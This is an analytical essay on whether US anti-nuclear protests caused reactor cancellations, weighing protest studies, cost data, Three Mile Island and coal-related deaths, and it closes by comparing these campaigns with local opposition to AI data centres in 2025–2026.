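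Sanders, Dann and colleagues (2019), in *Does Protest Turnout Affect Regulatory Policy?*, looked for an effect on the federal regulator instead. They estimated that each additional protester was associated with an increase of about $220 in the NRC's annual budget over two years. On that estimate, the 15,000 people who protested at Shoreham in June 1979 would correspond to an increase of about $3.3 million. The evidence is weak because the study covers only about two decades of annual budgets. The biggest protests also came just after Three Mile Island, when Congress had good reason to spend more on nuclear safety even without protests. It also isn't clear that a larger budget would have hurt the industry, since the NRC could have used the money to process licences faster.

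### How company decisions affected protests

Piazza and Perretti studied the reverse relationship, asking what happened to protest after a company cancelled or completed a reactor. They collected data on 237 reactors that companies planned from 1953 onwards, 108 of which were eventually cancelled, and matched the full set with the 341 anti-nuclear protests that the *New York Times* reported between 1960 and 1995.

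Their unit of analysis was a county in a given year. They included a county only once a company had proposed a reactor within 100 miles of it, which left 2,025 counties and almost 59,000 observations. They then compared each county with itself over time, adjusting for unemployment, income, education, voting, earlier protests and the national level of protest. Their main results were:

| Event within 100 miles | Change in anti-nuclear protests in the county |
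| --- | --- |
| A company has one more reactor planned | 18% more |
| A company completes a reactor | 14% fewer |
| A company cancels a reactor | 27% more |

These figures come from three versions of the model, each adding a variable. In the final version, which includes all three events, a completion is associated with 18 per cent fewer protests and an additional planned reactor with 28 per cent more.

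Piazza and Perretti interpret a cancellation as a victory that encourages activists and a completion as a defeat that leads them to give up. They cite Montague, Massachusetts, where activists who had defeated a proposed plant later helped found the Clamshell Alliance. If this interpretation is right, a company that cancels one reactor to placate its opponents may face more opposition to the next one. It would also mean that protests and cancellations were correlated partly because cancellations led to protests.

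Each completed reactor was also associated with a 2.3 per cent increase in protests about other subjects. For protests against nuclear weapons, the increase was about 25 per cent. Piazza and Perretti take this as a sign that defeated activists moved on to related causes, and some Clamshell members did join the peace movement. But cancelled reactors were associated with an even larger increase in weapons protests, about 32 per cent, which doesn't fit the idea that defeat drove people to change causes.

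A simpler explanation is timing. The study uses running totals of completed and cancelled reactors, which can only rise. Both were already high in the early 1980s, when protest against nuclear weapons grew rapidly with the Nuclear Freeze. The main models can't fully adjust for national trends like this, because they failed to produce results with a separate term for each year. A simpler type of model did allow those terms, and cancellations were still associated with more anti-nuclear protest and completions with less.

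The effects were also smaller than the percentages suggest. The average county in the data had about 0.005 reported anti-nuclear protests a year, or one every 200 years. A 27 per cent increase on that is about one more protest a year for every 700 counties. The estimate for cancellations is fairly uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 12 to 44 per cent.

### Why protest data are hard to interpret

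Protests were not random, because people protested mostly where companies proposed to build, and companies chose sites partly for their geology, population and politics. Piazza and Perretti leave out places such as Montana, where nobody had planned a reactor nearby. This solves only part of the problem, because the remaining counties still differed in ways that affected both protest and the fate of reactors. For example, activists might have chosen to fight plants that already looked vulnerable. Those plants would then have had more protests and more cancellations even if the protests achieved nothing.

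The order of events doesn't show whether a protest caused a regulatory decision. The NRC halted construction at Seabrook a week after the 1978 rally, but it did so because of the long-running dispute over the cooling system. A data set that recorded only the dates would make the halt look like a success for the protesters.

Deciding what counts as a victory is also difficult. Piazza and Perretti count every cancellation as one, whatever the company's reasons. The formal cancellation date can also be misleading. Northeast Utilities postponed Montague indefinitely before the large Seabrook occupation of 1977 but did not formally cancel it until 1980. A study that used the formal date would therefore place the victory three years after the occupation it supposedly inspired.

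Relying on newspaper reports also introduces errors. The *New York Times* is more likely to cover a small protest in New York than one in Alabama, and the data show few protests in the South and Midwest, where companies proposed many reactors. Piazza and Perretti checked for bias by searching an archive of about 1,400 local papers. Over time, the number of articles about nuclear protests had a 93 per cent correlation with their own count. The main difference was a spike in articles around 1986, probably because local papers also covered foreign protests after Chernobyl.

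That check supports the data on when protests happened but not where, and the study depends on comparing places. It also can't rule out that a cancellation changed press coverage. After a company dropped a reactor, an editor might have sent a reporter to a local protest that the paper would previously have ignored. Reported protests would then increase even if the actual number did not.

A count of protests also ignores most of the differences between them, so a dozen people with placards count as much as the Seabrook protest that led to 1,414 arrests. It omits election campaigns like the one on Long Island, which probably did more than the mass protest to close Shoreham.

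### Did protests cause cancellations?

The closest thing to a direct test is in Piazza's doctoral dissertation, *Firm Behavior and the Emergence of Activism in Stigmatized Industries* (2016), which has two relevant chapters. In one, Piazza and Perretti examine why companies cancelled some reactors and completed others. Piazza argues that general explanations, such as the oil crisis or Three Mile Island, can't explain the difference. By his count, companies cancelled 39 reactors and completed 67 in the ten years from 1980.

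The chapter examines 214 reactors that companies completed or cancelled between 1970 and 2000. Piazza focused mainly on public disapproval. To measure it, he classified about 5,700 *New York Times* articles on nuclear power as positive, negative or neutral, and calculated the share that were negative over the previous three years. When this share rose by one standard deviation, the odds that a company would cancel a reactor rose by about 13 per cent.

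The effect was smaller when the press was covering nuclear power heavily. In a summary from the authors' university, *When Too Much Is Too Much*, Snoeren reports that the effect could even reverse, apparently because people became used to the criticism. Companies that depended heavily on nuclear power were also less likely to retreat from it. If the result holds for other industries, campaigners would have more success with a company that can easily switch to something else.

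Protest is distinct from disapproval in the press, and the model includes it only as a background factor, measured by the number of anti-nuclear protests in the reactor's state over the previous two years. When Piazza discusses which background factors mattered, he mentions Three Mile Island, the type of reactor, the time since approval and the company's experience, but not protest.

The measure of disapproval is the same for every reactor in the country in a given year, so it can't explain why one company cancelled a reactor while another completed one at the same time. Any effect attributed to disapproval could also be due to something else that changed from year to year. Piazza adjusted for coal and oil prices, but his list of background factors doesn't include interest rates or the growth in electricity demand, both of which were becoming less favorable to nuclear power during the same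 period.

The choice of reactors also makes an effect of protest harder to find. Because the chapter is about companies' own decisions, it excludes reactors that a court or state government stopped, such as the two at Jamesport, on Long Island, which New York State rejected in 1980. Opponents are most likely to have won through a veto point in these cases. The sample is also limited to reactors that federal regulators had approved, so it leaves out plans that companies dropped earlier, when they had less to lose by giving in, as Pacific Gas and Electric did with Bodega Bay.

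Another chapter, written with Dan Wang of Columbia University, compares protests against planned reactors with each other. Companies were more likely to cancel a reactor after protests that made fewer demands and used a wider range of tactics, and less likely to cancel when other protests in the area were promoting different causes. If the relationship is causal, a coalition would do better to concentrate on stopping the reactor than to add demands about weapons, jobs and the environment, and to combine marches with other tactics.

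But a comparison among protests can't show that protesting was more effective than not protesting. Campaigners may also have become more focused and inventive when they sensed that a reactor was already in trouble. The 1979 Stock Exchange blockade, for example, added a new tactic when high interest rates were already making reactors hard to finance.

A convincing test would compare reactors that drew protests with reactors that did not, matched by stage of construction and by their owners' debts, costs and demand forecasts. The available records make this hard. When Piazza tried to check whether cost explained his results, he could estimate it for only 84 reactors, and companies had cancelled only ten of those.

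## Cost and cancellation records: what ended reactor orders, and what followed

American utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors by 1975, a year before the first occupation at Seabrook and four years before the accident at Three Mile Island. The large protests therefore can't have started the decline. Opponents may have contributed to it through hearings and lawsuits, which began earlier, and they may have made it harder for companies to finish reactors already ordered.

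### Orders and cancellations by year

In 1983 the Energy Information Administration, the federal government's energy statistics agency, published a study of cancelled reactors. The agency counted a reactor as ordered once a utility had committed to buying the main nuclear equipment, because a public announcement or a permit application cost the company very little.

| Year | Reactors ordered | Reactors cancelled |
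| --- | --- | --- |
| Before 1972 | 131 | 0 |
| 1972 | 38 | 7 |
| 1973 | 41 | 0 |
| 1974 | 28 | 7 |
| 1975 | 4 | 13 |
| 1976 | 3 | 1 |
| 1977 | 4 | 10 |
| 1978 | 2 | 14 |
| 1979 | 0 | 8 |
| 1980 | 0 | 16 |
| 1981 | 0 | 6 |
| 1982 | 0 | 18 |
| Total | 251 | 100 |

Other counts differ by a few reactors but show the same collapse. The turning point was 1974. An official report from that year, quoted in the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*, found that utilities had deferred about half of all nuclear projects in the second half of the year. It attributed this to worsening finances and lower demand forecasts. In the movement's most famous protest that year, Sam Lovejoy toppled a weather tower in Montague.

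Of the 100 cancellations, utilities made 52 before 1979. Koomey and Hultman (2011), in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*, put the pre-1979 share at about 40 per cent, probably because they also include cancellations after 1982.

Most cancellations before 1980 cost little because utilities had started building hardly any of the reactors, and many of the projects didn't yet have a site. Of the reactors cancelled between 1980 and 1982, 18 were under construction, and some were more than a quarter complete. The end of new orders and the abandonment of partly built plants were therefore several years apart and may have had different causes.

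### The reasons utilities gave

The Energy Information Administration took the reasons for each cancellation from state commissions' rulings or from the utilities themselves.

| Reason | Reactors |
| --- | --- |
| Lower forecasts of demand | 52 |
| Difficulty raising money | 44 |
| Changing or uncertain regulation | 38 |
| Alternatives had become cheaper | 18 |
| The state refused a certificate | 6 |

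The figures add up to more than 100 because utilities often gave several reasons. According to the study, this makes it impossible to weigh the reasons against each other, and a stated reason may not be the real one. A company that hoped to recover its losses from customers also had an interest in blaming events outside its control.

The study's notes on individual plants mention opponents of four reactors, though opposition is not one of the five main reasons. Local people strongly opposed Bell Station in New York because they expected it to warm Cayuga Lake. Environmentalists fought the use of the Hudson River to cool two reactors at Verplanck. The fourth reactor's construction permit expired during a delay that consumer groups had prolonged by intervening.

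California's 1976 moratorium affected four more reactors. Pacific Gas and Electric cancelled Stanislaus 1 and 2 in response, and San Diego's utility would have needed an exemption to build its two Sundesert reactors. In total, eight of the 100 reactors had a fairly direct link to opponents. Opponents may also have influenced some of the 38 cancellations that utilities blamed on regulation, but it's impossible to tell how many from the stated reasons.

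Some energy analysts use the share of ordered reactor capacity that utilities cancelled, 45 per cent, as a "failure rate" when they estimate how quickly countries can build new technologies. In a recent paper, *Beyond Aggregate Failure Rates*, Aksoy, Böse and colleagues in Berlin object that this single figure hides the turning point, the utilities' stated reasons and the economic conditions behind their decisions. They propose to study the cancellations reactor by reactor. The same objection applies to using the number of cancelled reactors to measure the movement's success.

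### Demand and money

Slower growth in demand best explains why new orders ended. Until 1972 the industry's regional councils expected peak demand to grow by about 7 per cent a year or more. By 1982 their forecasts ranged from 1.8 to 4.2 per cent. Demand nearly doubles in a decade at 7 per cent a year, but grows by only about a third at 3 per cent. A utility that had planned for 7 per cent growth and got 3 per cent needed roughly two-thirds less new capacity than planned.

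The 1973 oil embargo raised electricity prices and slowed the economy, but many utilities expected growth to recover and kept building. Utilities usually aim for capacity 15 to 20 per cent above peak demand. According to Koomey and Hultman, the national surplus reached 27 per cent in 1974 and 35 per cent in 1975, then stayed at 30 per cent or more until 1984.

The Tennessee Valley Authority's case helps separate the effect of falling demand from that of financing problems. As a federal body, it had no trouble raising capital, but its demand forecasts had fallen so far that it still couldn't justify finishing at least four of its reactors.

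Slower growth in demand can't be the whole explanation, though. From 1972 to 1982 utilities cancelled about 110,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity but only 23,000 megawatts of plants that burned coal, oil or gas. Slower growth reduced the need for both, but reactors were more vulnerable because they took longer to build, needed more capital and had less predictable costs.

Private utilities found it harder to pay for reactors. In the early 1960s they raised about 30 per cent of their new capital from outside investors, but by the early 1980s they needed to raise more than half that way. By then most of their shares sold for less than book value, which is the value of the shareholders' stake as recorded in the company's accounts. Selling new shares below book value lowers the book value of each existing share, so managers had good reason to build less.

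Interest rates peaked at around 20 per cent between 1979 and 1981. The peak came too late to explain why orders stopped, but at a very bad time for companies with half-built reactors.

After cancelling a reactor, a utility most commonly recovered its spending from customers over ten years, without earning a return on it. The Energy Information Administration estimated that under this arrangement investors bore only about 28 per cent of the loss, while customers bore 30 per cent and taxpayers 43 per cent. The taxpayers' share was so large because the utility could deduct the loss from its taxable income.

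A few states were stricter. Oregon voters passed a measure much like New Hampshire's ban on charging for unfinished plants, and the state's commissioner then refused to let two utilities recover their spending on three cancelled reactors.

### Why reactors became so expensive

Reactors that opened in 1972 cost an average of $217 per kilowatt of capacity, and those that opened in 1976 cost $560, according to the official figures that Montgomery and Quirk collected. General inflation explains only a small part of this increase.

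Montgomery and Quirk concluded that bottlenecks, meaning shortages and delays among builders, equipment suppliers and regulators, explained most of the increase before 1970. They attributed the later increase mainly to changes that intervenors had brought into the licensing process, including environmental reviews, antitrust reviews and stricter safety standards.

This is the strongest claim for the opponents' influence in any of the national cost studies here, and it comes from economists with no stake in the movement. But it rests on a historical narrative, because Montgomery and Quirk thought the data were too poor for a statistical model. They credited intervenors with changes that also had other causes. Congress had passed the environmental law that intervenors enforced at Calvert Cliffs, and regulators would have tightened some safety standards anyway as they learned from plants in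 operation. Montgomery and Quirk's evidence that new rules raised costs is stronger than their evidence that intervenors were responsible for the rules.

Later research also supports a large role for regulation. Kemp and Van Doren's *Nuclear Power in the Context of Climate Change* (2022) cites statistical studies which estimated that growing and unstable safety regulation raised construction costs by 10 to 25 per cent a year. At those rates, costs would rise by about 60 to 200 per cent over five years. In the worst cases, builders had to redo finished work because the rules had changed.

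*Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns* (2026) cites industry data showing that indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, made up 72 per cent of the increase in construction costs between 1976 and 1987. Most of the overall increase came from work to meet "accountability type requirements", including regulatory reviews, inspections and testing.

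Companies caused some of this work themselves. Koomey and Hultman report that utilities started building many reactors with as little as 10 per cent of the design complete, and moved to much larger plants before they had learned from the smaller ones. Regardless of what the regulator does, finishing a design during construction takes many engineers and supervisors.

Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, used five decades of American data to study why costs rose. Later plants based on an existing design cost more than the first one, according to MIT's *Study identifies reasons for soaring nuclear plant cost overruns in the U.S.*, even though companies normally get better at building something with practice. Changes in safety rules accounted for only some of the extra cost. For example, the cost of containment buildings more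 than doubled between 1976 and 2017, only partly because of safety regulation. Workers on recent projects were also up to 13 times less productive than the industry had expected.

### Did costs rise everywhere?

Comparing reactor costs across countries is one way to test how much American opponents mattered. The cause was probably the technology itself if costs rose just as fast where opponents had little influence, or something particular to the United States if they rose mainly there.

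Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus collected costs for 349 reactors in seven countries, more than half of all those ever built. *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, a summary from the Breakthrough Institute, the pro-nuclear research group where two of them worked, calls the United States an outlier. Costs rose more slowly in many other countries and fell in South Korea, so the study concludes that nuclear power does not inherently become more expensive.

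In *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) sharply disagree with the original study. They object that it uses "overnight" costs, which leave out interest as if a company could build a reactor in one night, and so hide much of the cost of delays. They also think the study's French figures are far too low. By their account, the French programme cost €106 billion, including interest and some missing engineering costs, compared with €73 billion in the study's source. They add that costs clearly fell in the modern era only in South Korea, whose figures came from the national utility without an independent audit.

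Lovering, Nordhaus and Yip (2017), in *Apples and oranges*, reply that their critics confuse the trend in reactor costs with the gap between a reactor's estimated and final cost. The distinction is fair, but it doesn't answer the objection about interest. More recent data support the view that costs can fall. AEI's *Can America Build Nuclear Again* reports that China's costs fell from about $5,180 per kilowatt at a plant it started in 1987 to about $1,300 for its latest design.

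Both sides' figures show costs rising in the United States, France, Canada and West Germany during the 1970s and 1980s. Opponents in France had few ways to obstruct a reactor, so the increase there suggests that American costs would have risen somewhat even without intervenors. American costs rose faster than French costs, and opponents may be part of the reason. But France also had one state company building standardised reactors, while dozens of American utilities ordered their own versions.

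### Why the causes can't be added up

Opponents could raise costs without appearing in any list of reasons for cancellation. An intervenor might win a ruling that led to a new rule for every reactor. Utilities would then have to change their designs and pay interest during the delay. Meanwhile, demand might fall or a competing coal plant might become cheaper. When a utility finally cancelled its reactor, it would truthfully cite finances or demand.

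An example with invented numbers shows why this makes it so hard to divide the blame. Suppose a reactor costs $1 billion to build and financing adds 20 per cent, for a total of $1.2 billion. The company will cancel it if the total goes above $2 billion. New rules raise the building cost by half, and high interest rates raise the financing charge to 60 per cent.

| | Normal interest | High interest |
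| --- | --- | --- |
| Old rules | $1.2 billion | $1.6 billion |
| New rules | $1.8 billion | $2.4 billion |

The new rules alone would add $0.6 billion and high interest rates alone would add $0.4 billion, but together they add $1.2 billion. The other $0.2 billion is interest on the extra building work, so it results from both changes. The company cancels only when both changes occur, so it is equally accurate to say that it would have kept the order without the new rules and that it would have kept the order without high interest rates.

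Montgomery and Quirk point out that utilities also postponed construction themselves when demand was weak or money was short. Those delays raised costs too, and a researcher who looked only at how long a project took might blame regulators or intervenors for them.

The Energy Information Administration didn't think the regulatory climate alone was a sufficient reason to cancel a reactor, but thought it could create a sufficient reason by raising costs and lengthening the schedule. The same is probably true of the campaigns, which did little to cause the collapse in orders but made reactors more expensive and slower to build when utilities could least afford it.

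### Three Mile Island

Equipment failures and operators' mistakes caused the meltdown at Three Mile Island on 28 March 1979. People nearby received an average radiation dose of 1.7 millirem, less than two days' exposure from natural sources, according to *The effect of TMI on the electric grid* (Poberejsky and Gex, 2024).

The accident had a much larger effect on the industry. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stopped issuing operating licences for ten months and wrote many new rules. Charles Komanoff, a nuclear cost analyst, detailed the changes he expected in his 1981 book *Power Plant Cost Escalation*, and Koomey and Hultman say his predictions largely came true.

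Some writers blame the accident for the end of reactor construction. The Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered* says that delays and costs soared at the plants then under construction, and that the United States stopped building reactors as a result. Poberejsky and Gex note that utilities cancelled 32 reactors during construction between 1980 and 1984, but only three before the accident.

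These are good reasons to think that the accident hurt plants under construction. But it can't have ended orders, which had already fallen to two in 1978. Costs were also rising quickly before the accident. In the data that Kemp and Van Doren summarise, overnight costs rose by 190 per cent across American reactors started in 1967 or later and finished before the accident, and by 50 to 200 per cent across those finished afterwards.

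Even the cancellations of half-built plants are hard to attribute to the accident, because interest rates peaked at almost the same time. The St. Lucie 2 reactor in Florida took only six years to build despite the new rules.

Utilities had 30 per cent or more spare capacity until at least 1984, so they had little reason to order reactors in those years, with or without the accident. The accident might still have prevented a recovery. Montgomery and Quirk wrote in 1978 that orders for large equipment come in cycles, so the slump could have been temporary.

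Before the accident, about 60 per cent of Americans supported building nuclear plants and 30 per cent opposed it. Within days they were evenly split, at about 45 per cent each. Support briefly recovered after a few months and then fell again. The National Academies' *The Social Acceptance Challenge* (2023) finds that opinion eventually settled into ambivalence, and that the same thing happened after the Chernobyl accident in 1986. The industry was already worried about its image in 1976, when Alvin Weinberg, one of its pioneers, called public acceptance "the question that we missed rather badly".

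### Lessons for an AI accident

An essay from a Stanford research fellowship uses Three Mile Island to predict how Americans might respond to an AI "warning shot", a serious AI accident that falls short of catastrophe. It argues that the public can turn against a technology quickly, even if few people understand it and the accident does little physical harm.

The essay attributes much of the reaction to timing and distrust. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a cover-up at a nuclear plant, had opened less than two weeks before the accident. In the first week of the crisis, the accident took up 40 per cent of television's evening news. The plant's owner made reassuring statements that it had to retract, and one spokesman ruled out a meltdown shortly before the NRC said one was possible.

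The essay advises people who want AI regulation to find allies and prepare detailed policies before an accident. It also suggests encouraging realistic fiction about dangerous AI. The risk of this advice is that people who misunderstand the danger may demand the wrong protection from it. In one poll after Three Mile Island, for example, 36 per cent of respondents thought the accident would produce a mushroom cloud.

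A single accident is weak evidence, as the essay acknowledges. The order figures give another reason for caution, because the industry was already shrinking when the Three Mile Island accident happened. An industry with growing sales and plenty of investors might recover from a similar accident. The advice to prepare policies early is sounder, since opinion on nuclear power settled again within several years.

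### Did reactors become safer?

Opponents often said they wanted safer reactors, and there is some evidence that they helped. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) found that politically liberal states became more likely to intervene in licensing from the 1970s, and that licensing took longer where states intervened more. Reactors that waited longer for an operating licence went on to have fewer minor safety incidents, after adjusting for their technology and age and for economic and political conditions.

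This supports Cohen's suggestion that delay had some value if regulators used the time to look more closely. But the study measured minor incidents, because serious accidents are too rare to compare. The companies that waited longest may also have differed in ways the adjustments missed, for example by using the time to train their staff.

After Three Mile Island, utilities also founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to evaluate one another's plants. They had a strong motive, since an accident at one company's reactor could turn the public against all of them. According to the fellowship essay, these evaluations did more for safety than the government's reforms because the industry's inspectors understood the plants better. Internal NRC reports suggested that the agency often failed to inspect plants at all.

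American reactors became more reliable. Poberejsky and Gex report that they produced about 60 per cent of their maximum output until 1985, but about 90 per cent by 2000. Fewer breakdowns probably meant fewer chances for an accident, though reliability isn't the same as safety. The figures also don't show how much of the improvement came from self-inspection, government rules or experience.

Opponents deserve some indirect credit if fear of another public backlash kept the companies behaving responsibly. But the accident probably did more than any campaign to persuade them.

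### What the missing reactors cost

Utilities that didn't build reactors often burned coal instead. When New York rejected the two Jamesport reactors in 1980, its siting board decided that a coal-fired plant would give the Long Island Lighting Company a better mix of fuels. Coal smoke kills people even when a plant runs normally, so opponents of nuclear power may have caused more deaths than they prevented.

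Poberejsky and Gex make the largest of these estimates. They combined data from other countries to approximate how the American industry would have grown without Three Mile Island. In their scenario, the United States has 200 more reactors, and reactors are about three times as powerful because research continued. Nuclear power supplies 94 per cent of grid electricity, compared with 18 per cent in reality. The scenario avoids 55 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions between 1979 and 2020, and about 2.3 million premature deaths.

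Those assumptions are too generous. American utilities had stopped ordering reactors before the accident, so the decline attributed to it in the scenario was already under way. The scenario's reactors are also more powerful than any country has ever built.

*Forgone benefits of disruption to nuclear power since late-1960’s* (2017) suggests that nuclear power might now cost about a tenth as much if costs had kept falling as they did before the late 1960s, and that no physical or technical reason prevented this. But the early American reactors were small prototypes or plants that manufacturers sold at a fixed price. Montgomery and Quirk say the manufacturers spent far more on the fixed-price plants than they charged. A trend based on such prices is weak evidence of what large reactors would have cost.

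A more modest calculation counts only the 100 reactors that utilities ordered and then cancelled. Running at 70 per cent of capacity, they would have produced about 670 billion kilowatt-hours a year. Coal plants emit roughly a kilogram of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, so replacing coal would have avoided about 20 billion tonnes over 30 years. At the ratio of deaths to emissions that Poberejsky and Gex used, that would have prevented more than 800,000 deaths.

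Opponents were responsible for only part of this. If they stopped only the eight reactors directly linked to them, their share would be more than 60,000 deaths. That estimate is probably too high, because demand was too weak to require every reactor and the Energy Information Administration expected completed plants to replace mainly oil and gas. But the numbers are large enough that the campaigns could have done serious harm even if they stopped only a few reactors.

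### The campaigners' reply

Opponents answer that reactors and coal were never the only choices. In *Nuclear Power* (2026), the analyst Komanoff recalls telling a huge rally in Washington, six weeks after Three Mile Island, that conservation, efficiency, wind and solar power could fill the gap left by reactors. Wind and solar were expensive then, and coal use grew, but slower growth in electricity demand made many reactors unnecessary.

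The anti-nuclear movement's argument about cost is its hardest to dismiss. Wealer, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *High-priced and dangerous*, argue that nuclear power has never been profitable and never will be. Kemp and Van Doren, of the libertarian Cato Institute, which has no sympathy for the movement, also find nuclear power very expensive. They estimate that electricity from a new American reactor would cost 14.4 cents per kilowatt-hour, against 7.9 cents for coal and 3.8 to 5.5 cents for gas. Unless construction became much cheaper, a reactor could compete with gas only if the government taxed carbon dioxide at $265 a tonne or more. If the same money can avoid more pollution elsewhere, a cancelled reactor may be no loss to the climate.

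Supporters of nuclear power reply that opponents helped make it expensive. The Breakthrough Institute's *The Death of Anti-Nuclearism* accuses the movement of the 1970s of "massively increasing the cost of nuclear energy" by frightening people about radiation. In this view, today's critics complain about a price their predecessors drove up. This is partly true, but the American evidence on poor management and the rise in French costs suggest that reactors would have been expensive anyway.

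The opponents also answer that the safety rules made reactors safer. Cooper's *Nuclear Safety and Nuclear Economics* describes the conflict between safety and cost as the central tension in the industry's history. Koomey and Hultman think some tightening of the rules after Three Mile Island was justified, even if regulators sometimes went too far. On this view, the early reactors were cheap partly because their owners hadn't yet paid to make them safe.

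Waste is a weaker objection to any single reactor, but it is a real political problem. The National Academies point out that without a permanent national site, a community that accepts a reactor may have to store its used fuel for a very long time.

Some former opponents now accept the case for reactors. California's legislature voted almost unanimously to keep Diablo Canyon open, against the wishes of the state's environmental groups. Komanoff, who told the 1979 rally that nuclear power was finished in the United States, now calls himself "a strong proponent" of building more plants.

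## Observations from AI: campaigns against data centres

AI developers need very large data centres, which are buildings full of computers, to train and run their models. Campaigns against these data centres resemble the campaigns against nuclear reactors more closely than other AI activism does, because residents are opposing big private construction projects that need public approval. Developers have abandoned many projects since 2025 after local opposition, but it is less clear that this has slowed AI development.

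### Groups, projects and moratoriums

Published counts of stopped projects differ widely because trackers define "stopped" differently. Data Center Watch, part of the consulting firm 10a Labs, monitors activist groups, officials and social media for clients who want to judge the political risks to their projects. Its total includes projects that opponents only delayed as well as those they blocked. Heatmap, an energy news outlet, uses regulatory filings, local media and a survey of officials to count cancellations that followed sustained local opposition.

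Relae, a climate consultancy formerly called Carbon Direct, has the strictest definition. It includes only projects that are at least 100 megawatts or that the developer described as serving AI, and only if the public record shows that opposition directly caused the setback (Gutierrez 2026, *Community Opposition to AI Data Centers*).

| Tracker | Period | Projects | Announced value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
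| Data Center Watch | 2025 | 48 | $156 billion |
| Data Center Watch | January–March 2026 | 75 | $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch | April–June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion |
| Heatmap | January–September 2026 | – | $260 billion |
| Relae | July–September 2026 | 16 | – |

Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) calls the surge early in the year a structural shift, but TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports that Data Center Watch's total fell by almost half in the second quarter. The other two trackers show a steep rise in the third. Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) attributes $130 billion of its total to that quarter. Johnson's *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (2026) reports that Relae counted 16 projects, up from seven a year earlier. McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) values the quarter's cancellations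 at $64 billion, about half of Heatmap's figure. Heatmap thinks even its own figure is too low, because only about 60 per cent of projects disclose their planned investment.

Data Center Watch counted 396 opposition groups at the end of 2025, 833 by March 2026 and 843 in the second quarter. They are active in every state except Hawaii. By comparison, Downey counted about three dozen new groups in the year after the 1977 occupation at Seabrook.

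Counts of local moratoriums have risen too. *Americans would rather live near a nuclear power plant* (Gioino, 2026) gave a total of 69 in May 2026. *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans* (Chang, 2026), published at the end of June, reported more than 300 bans and moratoriums since 2023. Scripps News published *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026) in October. The increase between May and June is too large to come only from new pauses, so the May count was probably incomplete.

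Many local pauses have no immediate effect. Boise, Idaho, adopted one in November although nobody had applied to build a large data centre there. Most bans are in metropolitan areas, while more of the new facilities are going to rural ones (Tilton 2026, *Most Data Center Bans Are in Metro Areas*).

State moratoriums could matter much more. Maine's governor vetoed one in April, but in July New York became the first state to adopt one, which lasts a year and covers data centres above 20 megawatts. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas announced a pause in August, three months after welcoming the industry.

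### What opponents object to

In a Gallup survey in March 2026, 71 per cent of Americans opposed building an AI data centre in their area, while 53 per cent opposed a nuclear plant. Gallup has asked about local reactors since 2001, and opposition has never gone above 63 per cent. The survey compares data centres with reactors as people see them today, so it doesn't show how data centres would have compared with Seabrook in 1977.

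Zweifel-Keegan reports in *A view from DC* that opposition to local data centres in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's surveys rose from 49 per cent in the spring to 61 per cent in the summer. Gallup's spring figure was 22 points higher than Annenberg's, which suggests that the question wording or answer choices affect the results a lot. The increase between Annenberg's surveys is therefore more informative than the level of opposition either pollster found.

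Few opponents of data centres seem to object mainly to AI. When Gallup asked them for their reasons in April, half mentioned strain on resources such as water, energy and farmland. About 22 per cent mentioned traffic and other effects on quality of life, a fifth mentioned utility bills, and 16 per cent mentioned pollution, especially noise. A smaller share expressed unease about AI itself.

Gutierrez studied nearly 500 documents from seven disputes and found that secrecy was the most consistent complaint. Developers had often hidden which company would use the data centre, and officials had signed non-disclosure agreements. Residents may object to a project partly because they learn about it after the important decisions seem to have been made.

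Some evidence suggests that opponents' motives go beyond their own neighbourhood. Fortune (2026) reports that only 8 per cent of opponents live near a data centre, so most aren't reacting to noise they can already hear. Lowther suggests in *The Pressure to Build Data Centers—and the Growing Pushback* that the real target may be the uses of AI. The Week's *Will the data center backlash halt AI’s advance?* quotes a related argument from *The Atlantic*, that people who can't stop Anthropic from distributing its Claude model can still object to a building at a council meeting. Some activists may be targeting AI itself, but the Gallup answers suggest that most opponents aren't.

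The two groups would settle for different things. A resident who worries about water or bills might accept a better cooling system, a special electricity price or a site in the next county. None of these would satisfy someone who fears the AI models. The Sierra Club's bargain over Diablo Canyon divided its members in the same way.

Moving a project also raises the question of who gets it instead. Gutierrez found that communities which stopped projects were slightly whiter than the national average and had modestly higher incomes. Almost none were poorer communities with more non-white residents. The study covers only projects that opponents stopped, so it can't show whether poorer communities fought and lost or didn't fight at all.

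### Project Jupiter in New Mexico

Project Jupiter, a campus planned by Oracle and the developer STACK Infrastructure, shows how permits can delay even a well-funded project. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, tracks the project through public filings. The developers planned to generate their own electricity from gas, so they needed state air permits and a new pipeline.

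- **November 2025:** The state received applications for two gas-fired power plants. Each would emit just under 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, the level at which stricter rules apply.
- **December 2025:** State regulators replied that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons.
- **March 2026:** The State Land Office refused to let the pipeline cross state land. The air regulators postponed their decision by three months and ordered a public hearing, citing about 7,155 comments and the applicant's plan to change its filings.
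- **April 2026:** Oracle withdrew the applications and proposed fuel cells, which would emit about 37 tons but still needed the gas. Staff at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which licenses pipelines, objected that this one lacked a clearance from the state's historic preservation office.
- **May 2026:** The federal commission opened a full review and demanded an analysis of other routes. The pipeline company replied that no other route was viable.

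The developers had planned to start operating in late 2026. Knuhtsen and colleagues now expect the site to have no power until 2029, although Oracle told investors in June that it would deliver in the first half of 2027.

According to Knuhtsen and colleagues, organised opposition slowed every step. But the developers also made the project fragile by designing two power plants to fit just below a legal limit and depending on a single pipeline. The dispute resembles the one over Seabrook's cooling water, where the agencies that halted work had authority over one technical part of the plant. Generating its own power made the project less dependent on a utility but created several new veto points.

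### Water rights and votes

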